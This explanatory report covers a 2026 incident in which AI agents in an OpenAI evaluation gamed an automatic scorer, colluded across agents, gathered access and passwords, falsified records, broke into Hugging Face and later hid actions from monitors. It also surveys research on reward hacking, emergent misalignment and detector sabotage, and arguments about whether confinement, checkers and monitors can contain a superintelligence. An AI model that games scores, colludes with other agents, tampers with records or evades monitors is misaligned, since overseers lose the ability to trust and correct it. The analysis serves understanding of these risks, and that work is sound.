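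Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark is true if the assigned goal was a high score, but much less so if it was the task itself. Each task asked for an attack that used a particular flaw, and an agent that fools the scorer has not carried out that attack. If OpenAI wanted the task done and the agents pursued the score instead, the agents already had an aim slightly different from the one people meant to give them.

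The way agents treated one another is stronger evidence of new aims. Nobody had asked any of them to improve another agent's score, yet some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent had a very large part of its budget left when others urged it to end its run early for an experiment. It worried that this "forfeits our chance", but eventually agreed. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started gathering access and passwords for the group. One agent, in the investigators' paraphrase, did some work for "the intellectual value" and because it might help a peer.

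The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose, since recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Helping the group could also benefit an agent later, because members shared what they learned. But the investigators saw many agents share discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and they noticed none that tried to use the others' work without contributing. Some agents do seem to have adopted the group's success as a goal in itself, at least for a while.

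Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents trying to steal answer keys. Giving her own view after the investigation, she judged that the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover. Her reasons included the scale of the cooperation, the ambition of the projects and the agents' efforts to alter their own records. At least 96 of the records contained false entries, though all the ones the investigators saw were small tests. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

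Cotra accepts that these agents made little effort to hide from people, because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Her takeover scenario requires them to develop longer-lasting aims and start hiding those aims from people. The incident makes such a change easier to imagine, but one large jump in bad behaviour doesn't show that another will follow.

Sceptics think that talk of AI systems' aims distracts from human mistakes. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says that attributing autonomy or intent to the models is a "convenient framing" because it lets OpenAI escape responsibility. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University told Live Science that people had relaxed the security controls and underestimated the model. OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. The company had not applied its monitoring system to the test, and it says the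 version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

However, OpenAI's negligence doesn't settle what the agents were pursuing. Khlaaf is right that the company is responsible, but it would be equally responsible if its agents had formed new aims.

Other critics object to how the agents are described. The newsletter Contraptions describes a dispute between people who see an early machine civilisation and people who see an ordinary security failure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that one popular account made the agents seem too human, with phrases such as "giddy with excitement". The agents did write things like "OH MY GOD!" when they found one another, but models learn from human writing and can reproduce its excitement without feeling any. This is a good reason to discount the tone of the messages,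 but a weaker reason to discount what the agents did, such as ending their own runs.

The agents in the incident seem to have mostly pursued a score too aggressively, while also picking up some goals from one another. Those goals stayed close to the test, since the group was mainly trying to help its members pass. Neither METR's nor OpenAI's account describes agents using their access for anything unrelated to the evaluations.

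### How training can produce unintended aims

Justin Cappos, a computer security professor, argues in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless somebody trains them not to. Training can also make this worse by rewarding the wrong means.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer rewards the successful ones, and a program adjusts the model so that similar attempts become more likely. If the scorer can't tell a solution from a trick, it rewards both. Suppose that honest attempts pass 10% of the time and tricks 90%, and that only 1% of attempts are tricks at first. If each round of training makes every kind of attempt more common in proportion to its pass rate, tricks make up about 8% of attempts after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. Real training changes the model in smaller steps, but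 in the same direction.

A model can also learn the wrong aim when the scoring has no mistakes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a system trained to play a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the system often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the developers could not have told from the scores which of the two the system had learned.

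Experiments in 2025 found that harmful behavior learned in one task can spread well beyond it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a computer security class. The results were mostly answers in conversation, so they show a change in what the model would say more than a plan it would carry out.

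Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing actions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where it could use them. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with imaginary criminals and to reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behavior disappeared.

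This is the best experimental evidence that training can produce goals nobody gave the system, because nobody had asked for or rewarded the sabotage. The evidence is limited because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks they knew were vulnerable to it. The system also might have sabotaged the cheating detector to protect its future scores, rather than as a goal in itself.

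OpenAI's account adds observational evidence from training. The company reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the test system became more common during the run, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased, which OpenAI believes grew out of training agents to work together. These findings fit what happened in July, but OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to it. A rise during one run doesn't show how much was due to the rewards and how much to growing ability.

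### What would show an ungiven end

The strongest sign that an AI system directs itself would be that it kept pursuing something that no longer helped with its task, gave up part of its score to do so, and pursued the same thing in unrelated tasks with different instructions. A single strange action is weak evidence, because it may be a mistake or a way of doing the task that observers don't understand.

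Researchers could follow up on the role of OpenAI's scorer by repeating the test in a sealed system and telling the agents, truthfully, that the correct flag is enough to pass. Agents pursuing only the score should submit the flag and stop. If some kept gathering passwords for the group, pursuing the score too hard would no longer explain their behaviour. A second version could give full marks for reporting that a task is impossible, a kind of stopping that OpenAI has begun to reward in training.

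Researchers can also change an agent's surroundings to help distinguish a lasting aim from a reaction to circumstances. After the incident, OpenAI found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to break into computer infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. But an agent that hid its aims whenever it thought people were watching could produce the same result, so researchers would also need to observe it in settings where it had no reason to suspect a test.

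According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The agreement between OpenAI and the investigators left out both questions. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't run the internal model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had quarantined it. OpenAI told them its own researchers had no access either.

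## Whether control is impossible in principle

OpenAI quarantined the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, so people can still confine today's systems once they notice a problem. Some writers argue that no human measure could contain a superintelligence. That claim covers measures nobody has invented yet, so tests of present-day models can't settle it. Its supporters rely on thought experiments and theorems about what computers can work out.

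### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". His prisoner gets only limited data from outside but thinks about a million times faster than its jailers, so each hour of their time gives it about 114 years to plan an escape. Vinge thought that a mind that was merely fast would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to find a way out.

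These figures assume that the prisoner keeps thinking while the guards sleep, but a program does nothing unless a computer runs it. The guards could stop the program after every message and restart it once they had discussed what it wrote, so their slowness would give it no extra time to think. They could also restart it from the same saved copy each time, so it remembered nothing of earlier attempts. But they would then lose much of the speed that made the machine worth building.

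Thinking time also can't replace information. A prisoner who has never seen the lock can spend a century imagining how it works, but has to try the door to find out. What an AI can learn and say therefore matters at least as much as how fast it thinks. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) discusses a proposal to let the AI give only yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, which is enough for many diagnoses but not for a speech that persuades a guard.

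If a confined AI can hold ordinary conversations, its human guards become the weak point. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) recounts five experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked to a human gatekeeper by text chat. The gatekeeper let him out in three of them, even though he had no speed advantage. Five informal games are weak evidence, but they suggest that an AI need not be superhuman to escape.

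The thought experiment assumes that the AI would want to escape because the reader would. An AI would try to escape only if its goals gave it a reason to, though according to the instrumental convergence argument, most goals would.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, was more hopeful. By Vinge's account, he agreed that superhuman machines were coming but argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. His argument is most convincing for results that are easier to check than to find. If a machine produces the two prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer without having to trust the machine. A new drug is harder to check, because some harm may appear only after years. Computer programs are among the most useful things an AI could produce, but no method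 can establish what every possible program will do.

### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues based an argument about superintelligence on that limit. They began with the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction.

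The proof about harm has four steps:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new program around it. The new program first runs T in isolation, where T can't affect anything, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T halts and harms nobody if T runs forever.
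4. Applying Harm to the new program would reveal whether T halts. Since no procedure can reveal this for every T, Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm could contain it in every case.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one after another and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute since the 18th century, says that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the safe will stay closed forever. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps and the safe stayed closed, but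 no number of such steps can show that it will never open.

If a program ever breaks a prohibition, anyone who watches it for long enough will see it happen. But no set of rules that a machine can check will approve every program that never breaks one. Secrecy is harder to verify, because an observer can't always confirm a leak either. If two reports should be identical and one is shorter, the observer may not be able to tell whether the program writing it has stopped or is only slow.

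### What the proof leaves open

A month after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras's theorem.

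A gatekeeper can also refuse any program that comes without a proof of safety. This would exclude some harmless programs, perhaps including the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture, but would never admit one that broke the rules. The theorem rules out perfectly sorting safe programs from unsafe ones, but keeping the unsafe ones out doesn't require perfect sorting.

Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argued that these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answers that such problems aren't arbitrary either, and that people could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That answer would be fair if developers built AI that way, but today's coding agents write and run programs all day, which is close to what Alfonseca and colleagues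 assumed.

They illustrated the difficulty with very small abstract computers that have only five internal states, about 40 of which nobody had then proved to run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. The example now counts against their argument, because it shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved completely for a large and difficult class of cases. But it took a large online collaboration to do this for machines far simpler than any AI model, and the work needed grows without limit as the machines get bigger.

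Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about the input and output of every program. Fox argues that the theorem doesn't apply because containment depends on more than output. A machine could, for example, write a secret in its memory and erase it again while somebody was watching. The four-step proof doesn't use the theorem, but it assumes that running T in isolation is harmless, and Fox's example casts doubt on that. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, though he rejects this argument for it.

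A proof that a program is harmless is also limited by how it defines harm. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless unless a new pathogen turns out to rely on nearly the same binding, in which case the work could help somebody make a weapon. Inspecting the AI's code would not reveal this danger, because it depends on a fact about the pathogen.

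### The price of built-in rules

Vinge objected to building rules into the machine's mind because effective rules would make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. Recent theoretical work supports the claim that such rules reduce ability. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI only from parts and operations that people have already proved safe. In its simplest design, a second program called a judge examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The system can then never give an answer that the judge forbids. However, it runs more slowly because the judge must check every output, and it is less accurate whenever the stock answer replaces a useful one.

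The design also needs a program that is sure to stop, since the judge can't examine an answer until the program finishes. A chatbot meets this condition if its developers limit the length of its replies, but an agent that calls the same model in a loop may not. In a 2025 *Scientific Reports* paper, Melo and colleagues therefore propose forcing every agent to finish within a set number of steps, which limits how long a task it can take on.

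If a program has a time limit, its safety is decidable in theory, because a checker can run it in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take nearly as long as the limit on some programs. Approving a program that may run for a year could therefore take about a year. Testing every input is no quicker, because an input of 300 bits, roughly 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

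Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a general AI can't be certified as permanently safe. He grants that people might verify one fixed system, but a proof about its current version doesn't cover the versions it later turns itself into. He shows that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether safety will survive the next change. A lasting certificate is therefore possible only for systems that have stopped changing, which he counts as narrow AI. Having a second general AI supervise the first doesn't help, because somebody would have to verify the supervisor.

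This theorem, too, is about a method that works for every system. Developers could demand a new proof for each new version and refuse to run any version without one. Gumbau Mezquita would rightly call that a sacrifice of speed or generality, but people could choose to make it. Present-day models also don't rewrite themselves while they run, so each new training run is an obvious time to check them. The greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to prove much about a network with billions of numbers. Großmann lists results showing that even simple properties of common kinds of neural network are extremely hard to verify in the worst case.

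Vinge's argument depends on how much ability a working product would lose, which none of these results measures, and on what buyers want. Suppose an unrestricted agent does a job for $10, but its mistakes are so unpredictable that checking its work takes $20 of a person's time. A restricted agent that costs $13 and needs $5 of checking is the better buy, at $18 instead of $30. Competition would then favour the restricted agent, but it would favour the unrestricted one where the forbidden actions are themselves the advantage, as in war or fraud, or where the buyer doesn't pay for the damage.

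### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that any combination of methods would be enough. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he observes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, though computer scientists normally make sure a problem isn't unsolvable before investing in it. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never completely safe AI.

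Yampolskiy supports his case with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do him good. He argues that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders and people who hand it over are no longer in charge.

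The example shows that control and safety can conflict, but not that control is impossible. A car could refuse to stop in fast traffic, stop at the next exit instead, and let its owner change either setting. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only if control and safety must both be complete. He does hold that partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake. He has a point about continuing risks, since a 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 63% over a century. But a yearly risk of 0.01% adds up to only about 1%, and most people would think that reduction well worth having.

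Yampolskiy quotes several people who disagree with him. Yudkowsky wrote that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. When Yudkowsky himself calls the task impossible, he means that he can't see how to do it. He said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure, so his pessimism is about the lack of time and second chances rather than a limit in principle. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano adds that early failures are weak evidence of impossibility, and that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help people agree not to build the machine.

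Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter accept that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. But designers may be able to build a system that doesn't try, they argue, because designers choose its goals. This answers Vinge's example of the prisoner better than stronger confinement would, provided that developers can give a system the goals they intend, which current training doesn't guarantee.

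If superior intelligence defeated every kind of control, machines would be unable to control smarter machines too. Yampolskiy cites an argument by Gans that an AI would face its own control problem whenever it switched on a more powerful AI. An AI that understood this would have a reason not to build its successor, and Good's chain of ever better machines might stop early.

### Floods and opponents

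People manage floods with forecasts, barriers and diversion channels, even though they don't fully control the river. Some of these methods work only because water doesn't anticipate what people will do.

A century of records is a good guide to how a river will behave next spring, because the river behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI that knew what its testers were looking for could behave well in every test and differently afterwards, and its test results would then be a poor guide to its later behavior. Some predictions would still hold. Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute what no computer can compute. A superintelligence would still need chips and electricity, and it would have no general solution to the halting problem.

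Barriers have a different problem. After the flood of 1953, Dutch engineers designed the sea defences of central Holland for a storm expected about once in 10,000 years, or about a 1% chance in a century. That estimate is meaningful because no one chooses when or where a storm strikes.

Alfonseca and colleagues say that program checkers can achieve, at best, a very small error rate. Suppose that a checker wrongly approves one harmful program in a million. That would be excellent protection against harmful programs that turned up by accident. But an AI with its own copy of the checker could privately test a thousand harmful programs a second and find one that passed in about 17 minutes, on average. Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, also suggest that the theoretical obstacle rarely matters for typical programs but becomes serious when somebody designs a program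 to exploit it.

The same AI would be in a much weaker position without a copy of the checker. It would have to submit its attempts to the real one, which would reject about a million before approving one, and people could shut the AI down after the first rejection. Against an opponent, keeping the checker secret and acting on failed attempts can matter more than halving the error rate.

A few barriers hold even against unlimited intelligence. If two people share a random key as long as their message, use it once and keep it secret, nobody can decode the message from the coded text, however intelligent they are. The coded text fits every possible message of that length equally well, so it gives no clue about which one was sent. This refutes the claim that no human measure could bind a superintelligence, though the superintelligence might still persuade or bribe somebody who has the key.

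Diversion is the method of control that holds up best when an AI can anticipate it. A 47-kilometre channel carries floodwater around the Canadian city of Winnipeg, and the water takes that route because it is easier. The equivalent for an AI is a permitted way to achieve its goal, such as earning full marks by reporting that a task is impossible. Foresight helps here, because an AI that understands the offer has more reason to accept it. The offer has to be worth more to the AI than what it could take by force, so diversion becomes harder as the AI becomes more powerful.

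One proposed way to control AI, setting AI systems against each other, has no counterpart in flood control. PsyPost's *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment problem* describes Hector Zenil's proposal to keep competing agents in balance so that no single system becomes dominant. These agents could anticipate each other's moves at machine speed, which human guards could not do. But the balance lasts only while the agents compete, and about 700 of the agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate joined the same attack.

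Towns also limit flood damage by not building on the flood plain. The equivalent for AI is deciding which power stations, bank accounts and laboratories to leave unconnected to it. An AI can foresee such a decision and still be unable to undo it, unless it finds somebody willing to make the connection.

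## Whether people can stop or slow AI development

If people don't build a superintelligence, they won't have to contain one. People have banned, abandoned or delayed promising technologies before, and in 2026 two of the leading AI companies halted some of their own training. These examples count against Vinge's view that competition would keep people from choosing not to build it.

### Technologies that people held back

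Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early and famous case for giving up dangerous research in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and the resources of a large state, but Joy expected that small groups could misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. He proposed that people stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, which he called "relinquishment", and that scientists swear an oath similar to the Hippocratic oath.

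Kurzweil objected that the same reasoning would mean cancelling treatments that people with cancer were waiting for. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that a ban on advanced AI would fail because the technology has many peaceful uses and is easy to hide. His point about hiding is much weaker now. In 2010 an AI researcher could work on an ordinary computer, but companies now train the leading models in data centres visible from the air.

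In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed technologies that people have held back. They include nuclear power, geoengineering, vaccines against group A streptococcus, and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. US regulators blocked human trials of the vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list shows that people sometimes turn down valuable technologies, but not how often, and Grace suggested that some of the weapons on it may not be useful.

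Human reproductive cloning seemed close in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries banned it, although the United Nations only adopted a non-binding declaration, and nobody has proved they cloned a person. People gave up very little by holding back. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone who tried the method on people would have had to expect many failed pregnancies, and few people wanted human clones.

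Restraint on editing human embryos has failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. No country rushed to catch up with him, because edited babies would take decades to give anyone an advantage, whereas an AI company that keeps going while others hold back can get ahead within months.

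President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and three years later countries began signing a convention against such weapons. Joy took this as his precedent, explaining that the Americans had realised the weapons took great effort to create but would afterwards be easy for others to copy. AI models are similar, since training one is very expensive but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. But generals had little use for germs, which act slowly and can infect their own troops, while armies and companies have many uses for AI.

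The convention also had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. If cheating on an AI agreement were as easy, a country would have much more to gain from it.

Nuclear testing is a closer parallel, because rivals gave up something they wanted. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the following month. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People feared radioactive fallout, and each government could detect the others' explosions from a distance.

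The treaty was also easier to accept because it allowed underground tests. The United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after signing. France and China didn't sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. So the treaty reduced the fallout without ending the arms race. AI developers might similarly agree to safer methods more readily than to a halt, but checking that they complied would be harder, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions from the outside.

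The best precedent for a temporary pause comes from biology. In July 1974, scientists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work go ahead. Few laboratories could do the experiments, public agencies paid for much of the research, and the scientists had a specific question to settle. Likewise, only a handful of companies can train a leading AI model, but they compete for customers and investors in a way that Berg's colleagues did not.

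### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had pledged not to develop more powerful models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* urged people to prepare for a possible slowdown. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a debate over whether such preparation made sense, and says the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed many participants. OpenAI responded to the break-in by stopping its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code. It says the security work that followed brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

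On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest run on 28 August. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

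*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared that month's lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler acknowledged that the comparison is flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement. Racing drivers slow down partly because officials penalize those who don't.

In September the companies came closer to an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's growing role in AI research. He proposed three steps:

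1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

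Amodei did not support the best-known earlier proposal, a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which no leading company adopted. He thought nobody would have known what to do with the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI on 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and none of the 2026 pauses has lasted close to a year.

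OpenAI's next pause lasted 11 days. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

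The company clearly used the short pause, but it may not have been long enough. METR and Redwood Research disclosed on 22 October that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

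On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company can still use the model to do research.

Anthropic announced the longest of these delays on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says it must slow down. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, while smaller research projects continue. It wanted at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, and it is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on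 top of the dozens already moved, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### What governments agreed to

President Trump rejected the September proposal and said "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development. China had some reason to be suspicious. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He was therefore asking China to cooperate on safety while accepting a permanent disadvantage.

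The two governments did agree in late September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. They also planned another exchange for November and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which commit them to exchanging views but not to slowing AI development. The incident channel may still be useful. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban treaty, although the hotline didn't cause the treaty.

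On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and it provides ways to check on the companies but doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

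He repeated this in November at a summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. He and President Xi Jinping did agree there that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, the US Treasury secretary said afterwards. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Even in writing, it would restrict how armies use AI, not how quickly companies develop it.

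### A halt by one company

The pauses show that a company can stop part of its training without collapsing, even when its rivals keep going. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. How much a pause hurts a company depends on its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead.

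Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a company has paused. The critical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors about a delay of "more than a month". It released new models on 9 November and sold shares to the public ten days later. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since lying in a prospectus carries legal risk.

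A pause by one company does little to reduce the risk from other companies' models. A report summarised by Fudan University concluded that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so it proposed that laboratories in several countries stop together. This is a fair objection to a long pause, but it applies less to a short one that repairs a specific fault. OpenAI's models were less likely to escape after the repairs, regardless of what its competitors were doing.

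### A coordinated slowdown

Several companies can slow down together only if each believes the others are doing it too. Amodei's outside evaluators are meant to provide evidence of this. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies also need legal protection, because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to limit production as a cartel. A law that applied to every company would solve this problem.

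Anthropic has proposed one form such a law could take. It already waits 14 days before using a new leading model for research that would make future models more capable, and it wants Congress to require all the leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait would have the greatest effect if each new model sped up work on the next. Suppose the first new model takes 120 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, the first four take 225 days, and the total never exceeds 240 days however many models follow. With a 60-day wait after each model, the first four take 465 days, and every later one adds at least 60 more.

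The calculation assumes that research stops during the wait. Companies could continue it with people and older models, so the actual delay would be smaller. Anthropic's rule also exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what counts as safety work.

China also complicates an American slowdown. Amodei estimates that the leading Chinese models are at most 6 to 12 months behind, and open-weight models are a similar distance behind the best closed ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the United States would lose its lead by pausing for a year. But followers often make progress by copying, such as by training a model on a stronger model's answers, so they would probably slow down too if the leaders stopped. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would go far beyond the point where the Americans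 stopped. Nobody has tested whether China would slow down, and a government that feared losing would be unlikely to try.

Companies' spending plans, however, are evidence against a complete shutdown of AI development and weaker evidence against a slowdown in training. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure and 77% more than the year before. Companies that have borrowed and built on this scale need income from their chips, but they can earn it by selling access to the models they already have, as Anthropic did while it delayed its next model.

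A slowdown has an advantage over the test ban because few organisations would have to agree to it. Four companies endorsed one in a single day. But there is no reliable way to detect cheating, and so far neither of the two governments that matter most supports a slowdown. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The heads of the leading companies have now said they want limits, so the race between their companies is no longer enough to explain why limits are lacking.

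### Chips, electricity and a lasting ban

In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on her colleagues to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A lasting ban would have to cover every country able to build superintelligence and stay in force when their governments changed. It would also need a way to stop people who ignored it.

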